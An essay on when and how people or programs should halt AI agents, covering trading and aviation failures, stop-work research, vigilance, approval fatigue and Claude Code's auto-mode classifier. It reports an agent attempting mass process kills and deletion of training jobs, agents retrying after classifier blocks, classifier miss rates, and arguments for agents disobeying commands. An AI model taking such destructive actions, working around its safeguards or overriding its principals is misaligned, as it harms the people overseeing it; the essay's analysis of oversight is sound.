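Automated trading, in which programs buy and sell shares faster than people can follow, is the industry that most resembles the use of software agents. Perez imagines an agent that liquidates an investor's portfolio before the investor can read the confirmations. Something similar happened in 2012 to Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, though no AI was involved.

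Knight had updated its order-routing software for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange that began on 1 August. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers but missed the last. The new code reused an old setting, which on the eighth server still activated a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function sent small orders to fill a larger one, but it could no longer detect when the larger order was complete, so it kept sending them. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 ordinary customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million.

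The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which fined the firm $12 million the following year, found that nobody had acted on 97 emails mentioning the error, which Knight's system had sent to staff before the market opened. The firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them on arrival. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and once the trading began, it left its technologists to find the fault while the market was open. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made it worse by activating the old function on those as well.

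At the invoice company, the clerk saw the problem but had no way to stop it. Knight's technologists had access to all the machines, but they used it to try to repair the system while it was still trading. A rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have saved most of the money. Such a rule is uncomfortable for a firm that trades for customers, because disconnecting a healthy system by mistake also costs money and annoys people, and the firm has to give someone permission in advance to make that mistake.

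European Union law requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, at any or all of the markets it is connected to. The rule is Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, titled "Kill functionality", which has applied since January 2018. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. It can then cancel one faulty program's orders without interrupting the others, which may make people less reluctant to act.

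Article 2 of the regulation also requires that compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, either have access to the kill function or can always reach someone who does. A trading firm would be in breach if the only person with access were an engineer who was asleep with his phone off. A related regulation requires the markets to be able to cancel a firm's orders, for example when the firm asks them to because it cannot delete the orders itself.

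Article 12 covers only orders that have not yet traded. Most of Knight's orders traded almost at once, so cancelling the rest would have recovered little, and the faulty server would have sent more. The firm also had to stop the program from submitting orders, and was still left with billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to own. The exchange cancelled the trades in only six stocks.

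### Who may restart

Under the offshore rules, anyone may stop the work, but only the person with ultimate work authority may allow it to resume. Section 250.1930 requires that person to first determine that the danger "does not exist or no longer exists", and then document the decision in writing as soon as practicable. The words "does not exist" cover cases like the painter who was wrong about the sling, where the job can resume without a repair because none was needed.

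It is sensible to restrict the right to restart work more than the right to stop it. Stopping a job requires only a reasonable suspicion, and a mistaken stop wastes time. Someone who restarts the job is vouching for the safety of everyone who goes back to work, and has to know enough to do so. The obvious weakness is that the company designates who may restart the job, and it loses money for every hour the job is stopped. The written record helps a little because it names the person who made the decision.

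Governments decide when grounded aircraft may fly again. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the type the next day and Europe followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first found no basis for grounding it. On 13 March the FAA issued an emergency grounding order, after satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two flights had behaved alike. Planes already in the air flew on to their destinations.

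The FAA stopped the fleet because two accidents resembled each other, months before the investigations ended. It required much more before it let the planes fly again. In both accidents, a system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the nose rose too far, and never to overpower the pilots. The FAA tested the changes in flight, and its administrator flew the revised aircraft himself.

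The FAA rescinded its order on 18 November 2020, after twenty months. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, the airline had to install the new software, separate some of the wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers. Pilots also had to complete new training that included time in a simulator. For newly built planes, the FAA took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, which it had partly delegated to Boeing.

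The FAA's decision applied only to the operators and airspace under its jurisdiction. European regulators reviewed the aircraft themselves and cleared it in January 2021, with some conditions of their own. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

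## Do people who may stop the work actually stop it?

Stop-work policies are common, but there is little evidence on how often people use them. A painter on an offshore platform who sees a frayed sling has the right to stop the lift, and only has to signal to the crane operator. He may still keep quiet because the sling will probably hold and the crew is in a hurry.

### Two accidents on one escalator

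Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston, shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026. The machinery caught his clothing, which tightened around his neck. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) reports that more than a dozen people passed him in the next 22 minutes and none pressed the emergency stop. A station employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

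Two of the passers-by pulled at him briefly before moving on. Since they tried to help, they may not have known about the button or thought of it. Perez notes that riders were passing on the staircase alongside, and some of them may have assumed that staff already knew, but the inspector on duty was working through the list of tasks for opening the station. The Asia Business Daily's *18 Minutes Until 911 Call* puts the delay before anyone called the emergency services at 18 minutes, while Perez puts it at about twenty.

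The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, then launched a campaign to remind riders that they could stop an escalator themselves. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that this time the person just ahead of her pressed the button, and she escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes.

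Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that the MBTA praised the rider, but two accidents can't show that the campaign worked. News outlets had published the video of the first accident in May, and many riders had probably heard about the button from it. The second victim also fell right behind somebody, who could hardly assume that another person was dealing with it.

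It must help to know where the stop button is. *Escalator Safety* (City of Cambridge, 2026) advises riders to note the buttons at the top and bottom of an escalator as they approach, which is much easier than looking for one while somebody is choking.

### What workers say about stopping

Unlike the passers-by at Davis station, who were unfamiliar with the machine, employees usually have training and a written policy. Safety+Health reports that the RAD Group, a Texas consulting firm, polled 2,600 workers in 14 countries. Nearly all said their workplace had a stop-work policy, yet more than 60% said they would not speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe.

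This figure is weak evidence because it comes from the firm's own director of training, and the article doesn't say how the firm chose the workers or worded the question. It also describes what people expect to do, which may differ from what they do. The director said that workers feared retribution, but he didn't say how many. Others worried that colleagues would ostracise them, or knew that another department would have to speed up to make up the lost production.

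Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) examined such reasons in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, using ten focus groups with people in various jobs in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping depends on the circumstances as well as on the individual's willingness. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, summarise the obstacles these workers described: fear of how others would respond, disagreement about whether a task was dangerous, doubt that anyone would find them credible, and concerns about job security.

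Participants in Weber's focus groups found stop-work policies useful because they could cite the policy as their reason for stopping. A new contractor who says "the rules require me to stop" doesn't have to tell an experienced crane operator that he is doing his job badly. Focus groups are good for finding such reasons, but they can't establish how often each one determines whether someone stops work. Participants may also remember dramatic stops better than routine ones.

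### Six crews at a water utility

Havinga and colleagues studied stops as they happened. One of them spent three months at a water utility, riding along in the trucks of six maintenance crews with ten operators in all. The crews repaired burst mains, leaks and broken valves, mostly on or near roads. Some crews had only one operator, trained in plumbing, and others also had an excavator driver. A central dispatch desk assigned the jobs, often based on vague reports from the public.

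The crews stopped jobs all the time. Operators working alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs to another crew, and in several cases did nothing first except look at the site. The two-person crews handed over a similar share of jobs untouched, though they finished whatever they started. On more than half of the days the researcher observed, a crew stopped at least one job. He recorded five reasons:

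- The job would be easier with tools the crew didn't have.
- It needed a bigger crew.
- It would take longer than the operator's shift.
- It would cut off many customers' water when they needed it most, such as around dinner time.
- The site was inside a rail corridor, and nobody had arranged the required railway observer.

Crews stopped a job by calling dispatch and describing what the next crew would need. They didn't have to prove that the job was unsafe, and dispatchers expected crews to hand some jobs back. New operators learned the work partly by sharing advice about which jobs to hand over. One operator dismissed "zero harm" as a motto, but said that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things".

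Written procedures had much less effect. Crews filled in a checklist on a tablet before hazardous tasks. In all but one crew, somebody said at least one item on that day's lists was impossible to satisfy. Some ticked the impossible items anyway, some left them blank and some put a cross. They didn't stop work over these items, because the next crew would arrive with the same tools and face the same checklist.

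The researcher saw only one stop that a checklist might explain, on a job in the rail corridor. The operator checked the location, called dispatch and his supervisor, and asked for a railway observer, all without opening the checklist, so he evidently knew the rule already. Unlike the impossible items, the company could meet this one by supplying an observer, which would make the next crew safer.

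Havinga and colleagues conclude that workers who stop jobs this routinely are unlikely to need a policy that permits it or training that gives them the courage to do it. Assertiveness training, which teaches people to challenge their superiors, is well established in aviation. Some courses have made people more willing to speak up during exercises, but Havinga and colleagues say the wider training programmes that include these courses have not been found to improve safety. They would rather give crews another way to get the job done, such as a specialist team that takes over difficult work.

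This account of the water utility is persuasive, but it doesn't show that policies and training are useless elsewhere. The study followed ten operators in one department, and Havinga and colleagues say it is difficult to know how far the findings generalise. They also defined a stop broadly, as any job that a crew considered not finishing at the assigned time or with the usual crew. That definition includes handing over a repair because the shift is ending, which takes no courage. The crews in these examples were also rearranging their own work, which is easier than interrupting somebody else's, as the painter would have to do.

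Safety manager Eric Bertolet told Safety+Health that frequent use of stop-work authority points to a larger problem in the workplace. That may be true where workers keep having to refuse dangerous tasks, but at the water utility, frequent stops mostly meant that dispatch had sent a crew to find out what a job required.

The crews were least willing to stop when stopping would make things worse for someone. They disliked leaving an open hole in the road, and felt more pressure to continue if a customer had no water. If a job was urgent and no other crew was available, they carried on. This supports the argument about alternatives, since the crews stopped easily only when somebody else could finish the job. It also means the study offers little evidence about the painter's situation, where stopping is awkward and the danger is immediate.

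### Pilots who land anyway

Airline pilots usually continue an unstable approach to a runway, even though they have the training and controls to stop and a rule for when to do so. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is still too fast or too high when close to landing. The pilots are then supposed to go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again. Perez, citing a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project by Blajev and Curtis, reports that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around.

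Pilots continue about 97 of every 100 unstable approaches, probably in part because most of these end in an ordinary landing. Occupational Health & Safety's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect*, a trade article with no data of its own, suggests that people who take a risk unharmed may start taking it routinely. A pilot who has landed safely from several unstable approaches has some reason to think the rule is too strict. He is also about a minute from landing, while a go-around uses more fuel and time and carries some risk of its own.

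The figure complicates Havinga and colleagues' advice, since a go-around is another way to finish the job and pilots still rarely choose it. This may be because pilots have to fly the second approach themselves, whereas a water crew hands the job to other people and leaves. An alternative probably has to relieve the person who stops of the job. Perez notes that aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

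### People who supervise agents

None of this research observed people supervising AI agents, so it takes some judgement to decide which causes carry over.

What a person risks by stopping an agent depends on whose agent it is. A programmer who halts an agent on her own laptop may lose a few minutes' work, but she annoys nobody. The accounts clerk at the invoice company would be interrupting another department because of something she saw on a bank statement. If she were wrong, everyone would know she had delayed the suppliers' payments, but the company might never learn how much she had saved it if she were right. She also has less reason to act for her own safety than the two men at the Whirlpool factory, who could have fallen through the screen, because a runaway payment agent won't injure her.

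People can defer to agents as well as to colleagues. A user supervising her own agent has little fear of embarrassing a colleague, because the agent has no rank and can't take offence. But Occupational Health & Safety points out that people hesitate to challenge someone more experienced, and a junior programmer may feel the same about an agent that usually writes better code than she does. She may also be reluctant to stop a system that her manager chose and keeps praising.

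Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. It is a serious risk for a company that sends its agents' alerts to a shared inbox, but it shouldn't affect a user working alone with an agent. According to Occupational Health & Safety, people are less likely to answer an email the more recipients it has. Diffusion of responsibility may be part of the reason nobody at Knight Capital acted on the emails about its trading error. The usual remedy is to name one person on each shift who has to respond.

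The bystander effect has limits even among strangers. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage by Philpot and colleagues, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Each person in a crowd may be less likely to help than someone alone, but somebody usually does. A fight is easier to recognise than a wrong payment, though, so this should give a company little comfort.

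People may also let work continue because they have no other way to finish it, and this cause probably carries over best to AI agents. Someone who halts an agent in the evening often inherits its unfinished work and may have to do it by hand. Restarting the same agent with the same instructions is like sending a second water crew with the same tools. The company could instead provide something like the utility's dispatch desk, where a halted job goes into a queue with a note on what it needs and another person takes over. The clerk could then put the doubtful payments on hold and go home, and the accounts team would check them in the morning.

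Engineers supervising an agent will probably share the pilots' reluctance to stop when close to landing. An engineer who sees something odd when the database migration is nine-tenths complete will be tempted to let it finish, particularly as the shop is closed until it does. Stopping would also leave a half-copied table for somebody else to deal with, like the hole in the road. Designers can make stopping easier by giving the agent frequent points where someone can safely stop it.

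### False stops

If stopping becomes easier, some people will stop things for no good reason. Perez reports that one British train operator, Greater Anglia, counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. That is about four a week, with an average delay of 19 minutes each. This is a fairly small nuisance for a company that carries tens of millions of passengers a year.

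The figures cover only deliberate misuse by members of the public. They don't include passengers who pulled the alarm by honest mistake or show how many alarms were justified, so nobody can calculate from them whether the alarms do more good than harm. Malicious stops should be rarer inside a company whose employees each have their own account, though honest mistakes will be more common.

A high proportion of false stops doesn't by itself show that people stop too often, because a false stop may cost much less than a missed fault. Suppose a needless hold on the evening's payments costs £200 in staff time and late fees, while a faulty run that nobody stops costs £20,000. Holding the payments is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above about 1%. If a clerk holds runs that each have a chance of a fault just above 1%, about 99 in 100 holds will be needless, but the holds will still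 save money on average.

This calculation leaves out how needless holds affect everyone else's attention. When alarms sounded at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed the high pressure to a common, long-standing problem. A toxic gas release killed four workers. If the clerk's first thirty holds are all needless, the accounts team may release the thirty-first without checking it.

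It is usually better to make false stops less disruptive than to let fewer people stop the work. Between stations, for example, the London Underground's passenger alarm only alerts the driver. But people need to know that the alarm has reached someone. At Holland Park in 2013, an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The clerk's hold button should likewise confirm at once that the payments have stopped, or she may go looking for the engineer's password.

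## Can a person halt an agent in time, or must a machine do it?

A hold button would help the accounts clerk only if she pressed it soon enough. A human halt involves four delays: somebody has to notice the fault, decide that it justifies a stop, and reach a control, and then the stop has to take effect. Counting from the agent's first wrong action, the halt prevents irreversible harm only if

noticing + deciding + reaching the control + taking effect < time to irreversible harm.

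### Adding up the delays

Suppose the invoice agent sends a payment of about £400 every five seconds, and at half past eight one evening it starts paying last week's invoices again. The clerk notices at nine, and the engineer ends the process at ten. The table compares that evening with one when a supervisor watches the payment log as it scrolls. The figures are invented and assume a fairly alert supervisor.

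| | Clerk, manager and engineer | Supervisor watching the log |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 30 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Deciding | 20 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Reaching the control | 39 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Taking effect | 1 minute | 5 seconds |
| Total delay | 90 minutes | 105 seconds |
| Wrong payments sent | 1,080 | 21 |
| Money sent | £432,000 | £8,400 |

If the company can absorb only ten wrong payments, the agent reaches that limit in 50 seconds, and even the supervisor is too late. A better stop button wouldn't help, because 90 seconds pass before she reaches for it.

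It may be easier to give the supervisor more time. If the program around the agent held each payment for ten minutes before releasing it to the bank, she could cancel even the first wrong payment with eight minutes to spare. The clerk would need a hold of more than 90 minutes, which would be acceptable for invoices that nobody expects the company to pay before morning. The company could also slow the agent to one payment a minute, so ten wrong payments would take about ten minutes.

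Some actions do all their harm at once. If an agent deletes a database with no backup, or publishes a confidential file, the damage is done by the time the action appears in a log. Monitoring with a veto can't prevent this, however alert the person is, so a person or a program has to check the action before the agent takes it.

### How well people watch

The delay in noticing a problem is the hardest to shorten, because people who watch for rare events miss many of them. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s to find out how long airborne radar operators should work in one shift. In *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, Shalev writes that participants watched a pointer that moved one step around a blank face every second, and reported when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, about once every hundred moves.

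After half an hour, participants missed far more of the skips, and they did not improve during the rest of a session that could last two hours. A half-hour break restored their performance completely. Mackworth also told some participants that an aircraft on a second display had entered a danger zone and that they should expect more signals, but this made no difference. A company should therefore expect shift changes to help more than reminders to stay alert.

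*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on vigilance, reports results from three laboratories where people had to detect signals that came about 30 times an hour. In one, the share they detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just over 50% within 80 to 120 minutes. Serious mistakes by a working agent should be much rarer than 30 an hour, which probably makes them harder to catch. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, described in the review, people detected a smaller share of targets when targets were less common.

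Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking. The cause matters for the design of a stop, because reducing the consequences of false stops should help a reluctant supervisor but not one whose attention has wandered.

An engineer reading an agent's log has a more interesting task than a laboratory volunteer watching a pointer, and more at stake. But she is also likely to be doing something else at the same time, since companies generally use agents to free their staff for other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence of automation-induced "complacency", in which people fail to notice that an automated system has stopped working properly. People detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, but did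 worse when they had other tasks as well.

Handing over the work can also lengthen the second delay, deciding. People who no longer do a task themselves lose track of its state and struggle to take over when the automation fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people worked through simulations in which the automation sometimes failed. While it worked, they performed best when it carried out the task for them, but when it failed, those who had not been carrying out the task recovered worse. Similarly, an engineer who looks up after an hour may have to work out what the agent has done to the database before she can tell whether its latest command is wrong.

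*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had systematically tested how the degree of automation affects people, and that their results were mixed. The decline in vigilance is much better established.

### People and models watching the same work

In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), people intervened less often and later than language models did. A small language model acted as a student, solving problems step by step. Its reasoning appeared 50 characters at a time to a teacher, who could interrupt only once. The teachers were four larger language models and 25 people recruited online. Each person watched six attempts drawn from a set of 30 brain teasers.

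The people intervened in 74% of cases and the models in 94%. On average, the people intervened 74% of the way through the student's reasoning, and the models 24% of the way through. Even when the student would have reached the right answer alone, the models intervened 72% of the time, compared with 37% for the people. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

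This experiment can't establish that people are too slow to supervise agents. A tutor has good reason to wait, since students learn by struggling, and nothing bad happened while the participants waited. They revealed the text at their own pace, so "74% of the way through" gives their position in the text, not their reaction time. Some of their interventions were praise. The student was also a simulation that only produced reasoning, whereas an agent can delete files and spend money.

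The false alarms are more relevant to stop authority. A model that interrupts early tends to meet the time condition but may also stop a lot of work that would have turned out well. Teo and colleagues tested this by showing another set of teacher models the whole attempt and the verdict on the answer before they decided whether to interrupt. These models never interrupted a student who had been right, but nobody supervising a running agent has that information.

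### Approval and its habits

Requiring a person's approval before the agent acts removes the time pressure, because the agent waits however long the person takes. But somebody must answer every request, and people who answer hundreds of similar requests stop reading them.

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

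Most commands a programming agent proposes are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

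Anthropic ran the same commands through a classifier, a program that decides which proposed actions to allow or block. It blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so for this kind of prompt, requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

These are a company's own figures for its own product, and the test probably made people look worse than they are. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they worked in an environment set up for the study, where a disaster would not have harmed them. A programmer whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the drop after 50 prompts, because it was the same for the early prompts as for the late ones.

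Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier does the checking. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode, and some may switch to manual approval when a job is dangerous. In addition, a model rather than a person graded the harm.

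Users are much less compliant when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of these plans. Some of these rejections surely reflect taste, not danger. Still, people seem to consider a question carefully when it comes up only occasionally and concerns something they care about. That favours the few significant checkpoints IMDA recommends over a prompt for every command. The finance manager could approve the evening's list of invoices once, before the agent sends anything, and would probably notice if the list matched last week's.

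### When the classifier halts the agent

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, but initially left it optional for large organisations. In this mode, the agent can read files and make ordinary edits within the project without a check. A classifier compares riskier actions with what the user asked for and blocks those that look destructive or unauthorised.

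When the program blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason, and the agent keeps running and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program stops the agent and prompts the user. If the agent is running without an interface, the program can't prompt anyone, so it ends the process.

Ending the session at every refusal would keep many long jobs from finishing. Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If those errors were independent, a job of 250 harmless actions would have only about a 37% chance of finishing without a wrongful block. Refusing a single action and letting the agent try again disrupts the job much less, and the limits of three and twenty are for an agent that keeps trying to get past the refusals.

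The classifier also let through 17% of a set of dangerous actions that Anthropic's agents had attempted in real work, though the set had only 52 actions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. A quick first check missed 6.6% of them but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic added a slower second check that removed most of the needless blocks but let more of the dangerous actions through. The invoice company faces the same trade-off between missing bad actions and blocking harmless ones when it sets a threshold for duplicate payments. Better software makes that choice easier but doesn't remove it.

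When the limit is reached, the decision returns to a user like those who approved 86% of the planted commands. People do pay more attention to unusual requests, such as one that arrives after three refusals. But the user may have been away for hours and will have to reconstruct what the agent was doing. If nobody is there and the program ends the process, whatever the agent was changing may be left half-finished, as the online shop was after someone killed its database migration.

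Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. It considers switching to auto mode arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command, though the testers suggest that few people do this for long.

### Stopping without asking

Some harm happens too quickly for a person to stop. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to end processes in about two thousand running units of software at once, and queued deletions that would have destroyed active training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran, while an engineer who first saw them in a log would have been too late to prevent the damage.

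For this reason, chemical plants have long used safety instrumented systems that shut down a process without an operator's approval. Their task is easier than supervising an agent because they monitor quantities with known limits, such as pressure, and engineers have already worked out a safe state for the plant. No instrument measures whether a user would have wanted a particular command. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to tidy up some proposed changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

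Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, explain why this sort of mistake is so dangerous in a machine with authority. They call such a machine "literal-minded" because it can't tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it does the right thing for a situation that doesn't exist. "Strong" means the machine has the authority to act on its own, and "silent" means people can't easily see what it is doing or about to do. They add that such systems are also hard to redirect once they go wrong.

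The main example is MCAS, the nose-lowering system in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Airliners also have envelope protection, software that can take control from the pilots when its readings indicate that the aircraft is leaving safe limits. The designers and the industry grant that authority, not the pilots. MCAS could similarly act on its own. Its commands were about twice as strong as the pilot's, and although it could switch off after ten seconds, it started again five seconds later as long as its faulty sensor showed the nose too high.

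The first crew didn't know MCAS existed, so they had little chance of noticing what was wrong or deciding what to do. After that accident, Boeing's recommended procedure told pilots to use a hand wheel to move the tail surface that MCAS controlled. The second crew knew to stop MCAS by turning off the electric controls, but at their speed the forces on the tail were too great for the wheel, which left them without enough control to recover. Their only other option was to turn the electric controls back on, which also turned MCAS back on.

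MCAS is an imperfect comparison for a machine that only halts things, because it moved the aircraft, while a classifier that refuses a command leaves things as they were. Wrongly holding an invoice costs a late fee. If the program could also reverse payments or close the supplier's account, a false reading could do far more damage, and somebody would need to be able to stop it quickly. Even a refusal can be dangerous when it blocks the action that would bring the system to a safe state, such as reopening the shop after the migration.

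Dekker and Woods want designers to treat this kind of misbehaviour as a leading way for a system to fail, and to make sure people can see what the system is doing and redirect it. They don't argue that machines should have no authority. The invoice company's program can therefore still hold doubtful payments, but it should report each hold as it happens, give the reason, and let a named person release the money. Claude Code's auto mode is easy to override because users can leave it with a keystroke.

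If a supervisor can easily override a machine's mistaken stop, an impatient supervisor can use the same control to remove the safeguard altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. A sensible compromise is to make it quick to override one decision but slow to switch off the whole safeguard, or to require someone other than the impatient supervisor to switch it off.

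Giving a machine stop authority therefore makes the most sense when harm comes quickly, the signal is clear, and a mistaken stop leaves things safe. A person should be better at judging a slow, ambiguous problem, such as whether a report has drifted from its purpose, as long as the agent doesn't ask her about every paragraph. The invoice company can have a program hold any payment with the same supplier, amount and invoice number as an earlier one, and have a person decide whether to release it.

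### An agent that refuses the order

In these examples, a separate program halts the agent. Mirsky goes further in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, arguing that the agent itself should sometimes refuse a person's command. Her model is the guide dog, which learns to ignore a command to cross the road when a car is coming. The dog is closer to the danger and notices it before the handler can, so waiting for the handler to change the order would take too long.

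Mirsky builds on a five-step model that she developed with Peter Stone. A robot guide would work through it roughly as follows:

1. It keeps a standing goal, which is the handler's safety.
2. It works out what the handler wants now, such as to reach a shop.
3. It infers the route the handler has in mind.
4. It checks whether that route conflicts with either goal.
5. If it finds a conflict, it suggests another route, asks a question or, if necessary, refuses.

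The third step can give a person much more time to decide. Mirsky describes a robot that could safely take the next turn but recognises that the route leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. If it proposes a different route now, the handler has several minutes to discuss it. A robot that only checked the next movement would refuse at the kerb, with traffic approaching. Similarly, an agent that compared the whole invoice list with last week's payments before it began could give the finance manager all afternoon to decide.

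The argument rests largely on examples, and it holds only if the machine is right about the conflict. A guide dog judges cars, which are easy to recognise, and its trainers have often watched it do this. An agent that refuses an order may have misunderstood what the order was for, as the classifier misunderstood what users had agreed to.

Some of Mirsky's examples also go well beyond refusing to move. At her fourth level of autonomy, a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. At the fifth, disobedience means rejecting the mission altogether. The robot may be right about the fire, but a company that lets it break the fence has given it the power to cross a boundary whenever its own reading of the situation seems to justify it, and a wrong reading would lead to a failure much like that of MCAS.

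The guide dog's refusal is much easier to accept because the pair stay on the pavement, where the handler can object, wait or ask somebody else. A company can likewise judge an agent's decision by whether it leaves people time to object. It could let the invoice agent decline to pay a bill that the finance manager has approved, if the bill looks like a duplicate and the agent tells her so, but it should not let the agent pay a bill that she has told it to hold.

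## Do agents stop and ask for help at the right moments?

A request for help takes most of the time pressure off people, but only if the invoice agent asks about incorrect payments without asking about so many correct ones that the finance manager stops reading its messages.

### How to make an agent ask

The simplest method is a fixed rule. The company lists the actions that need a person's consent, such as any payment above £10,000, and the program around the agent holds each one until somebody answers. This works even when the model is confident and wrong, because the model doesn't decide which actions are held. But a rule can't cover a danger that nobody thought to list, and a very long list produces what the programmer Simon Willison calls "confirmation fatigue".

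A developer can also train the model to ask for help by giving it tasks with missing information and rewarding useful questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, did this with Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model. The model received 0.3 points for each question about missing information and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it received a bonus based on the share of the gaps it had found.

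These numbers determine how many needless questions people will get. Ignoring the bonus, the model gains from asking whenever the chance that its question is useful exceeds one in four. Deducting 0.3 for a wasted question would raise that threshold to one in two, so the agent would ask less often.

After training, the model found more of the gaps and wasted fewer questions. A model trained only on database queries also got better at asking during programming tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that the training taught a fairly general skill, but the evaluation used only 30 tasks of each kind. *CLEAT* (2026) describes another trained agent, which asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases, including those with clear instructions. Training makes good questions more likely, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how often the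 agent will go wrong without asking.

A third method is to measure the model's uncertainty and have the program ask a person whenever that uncertainty passes a threshold. But a model's confidence is not a reliable probability. A model that is 90% confident may be right much less than 90% of the time, so someone has to set the threshold by testing the model on cases with known answers.

### A threshold with a guarantee

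*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to set such a threshold for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot should ask which one, but not if there is only one bowl.

Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's confidence into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. At each step, the robot's program does the following:

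1. The model proposes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from calibration. The builder collects N past situations, labels the right action in each, and gives each situation a score:

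score = 1 − the model's confidence in the right action

A high score means the model thought the right action unlikely. The builder then chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number, is called q, and the program keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. For a new situation of the same kind,

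P(the right action is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε.

Suppose the invoice company calibrates its agent on nine old invoices and accepts a failure rate of 20%. The agent's confidence in the right action was 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. Subtracting each from 1 gives scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. The company uses the score at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.60, so the threshold is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. If it accepts only 10% failures, it must use the ninth score, 0.80, and the threshold falls to 0.20.

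| New invoice | Pay | Hold | Return to supplier | At 20% failures | At 10% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Pays | Pays |
| B | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Pays | Asks: pay or hold? |
| C | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | Asks: pay or hold? | Asks: pay or hold? |

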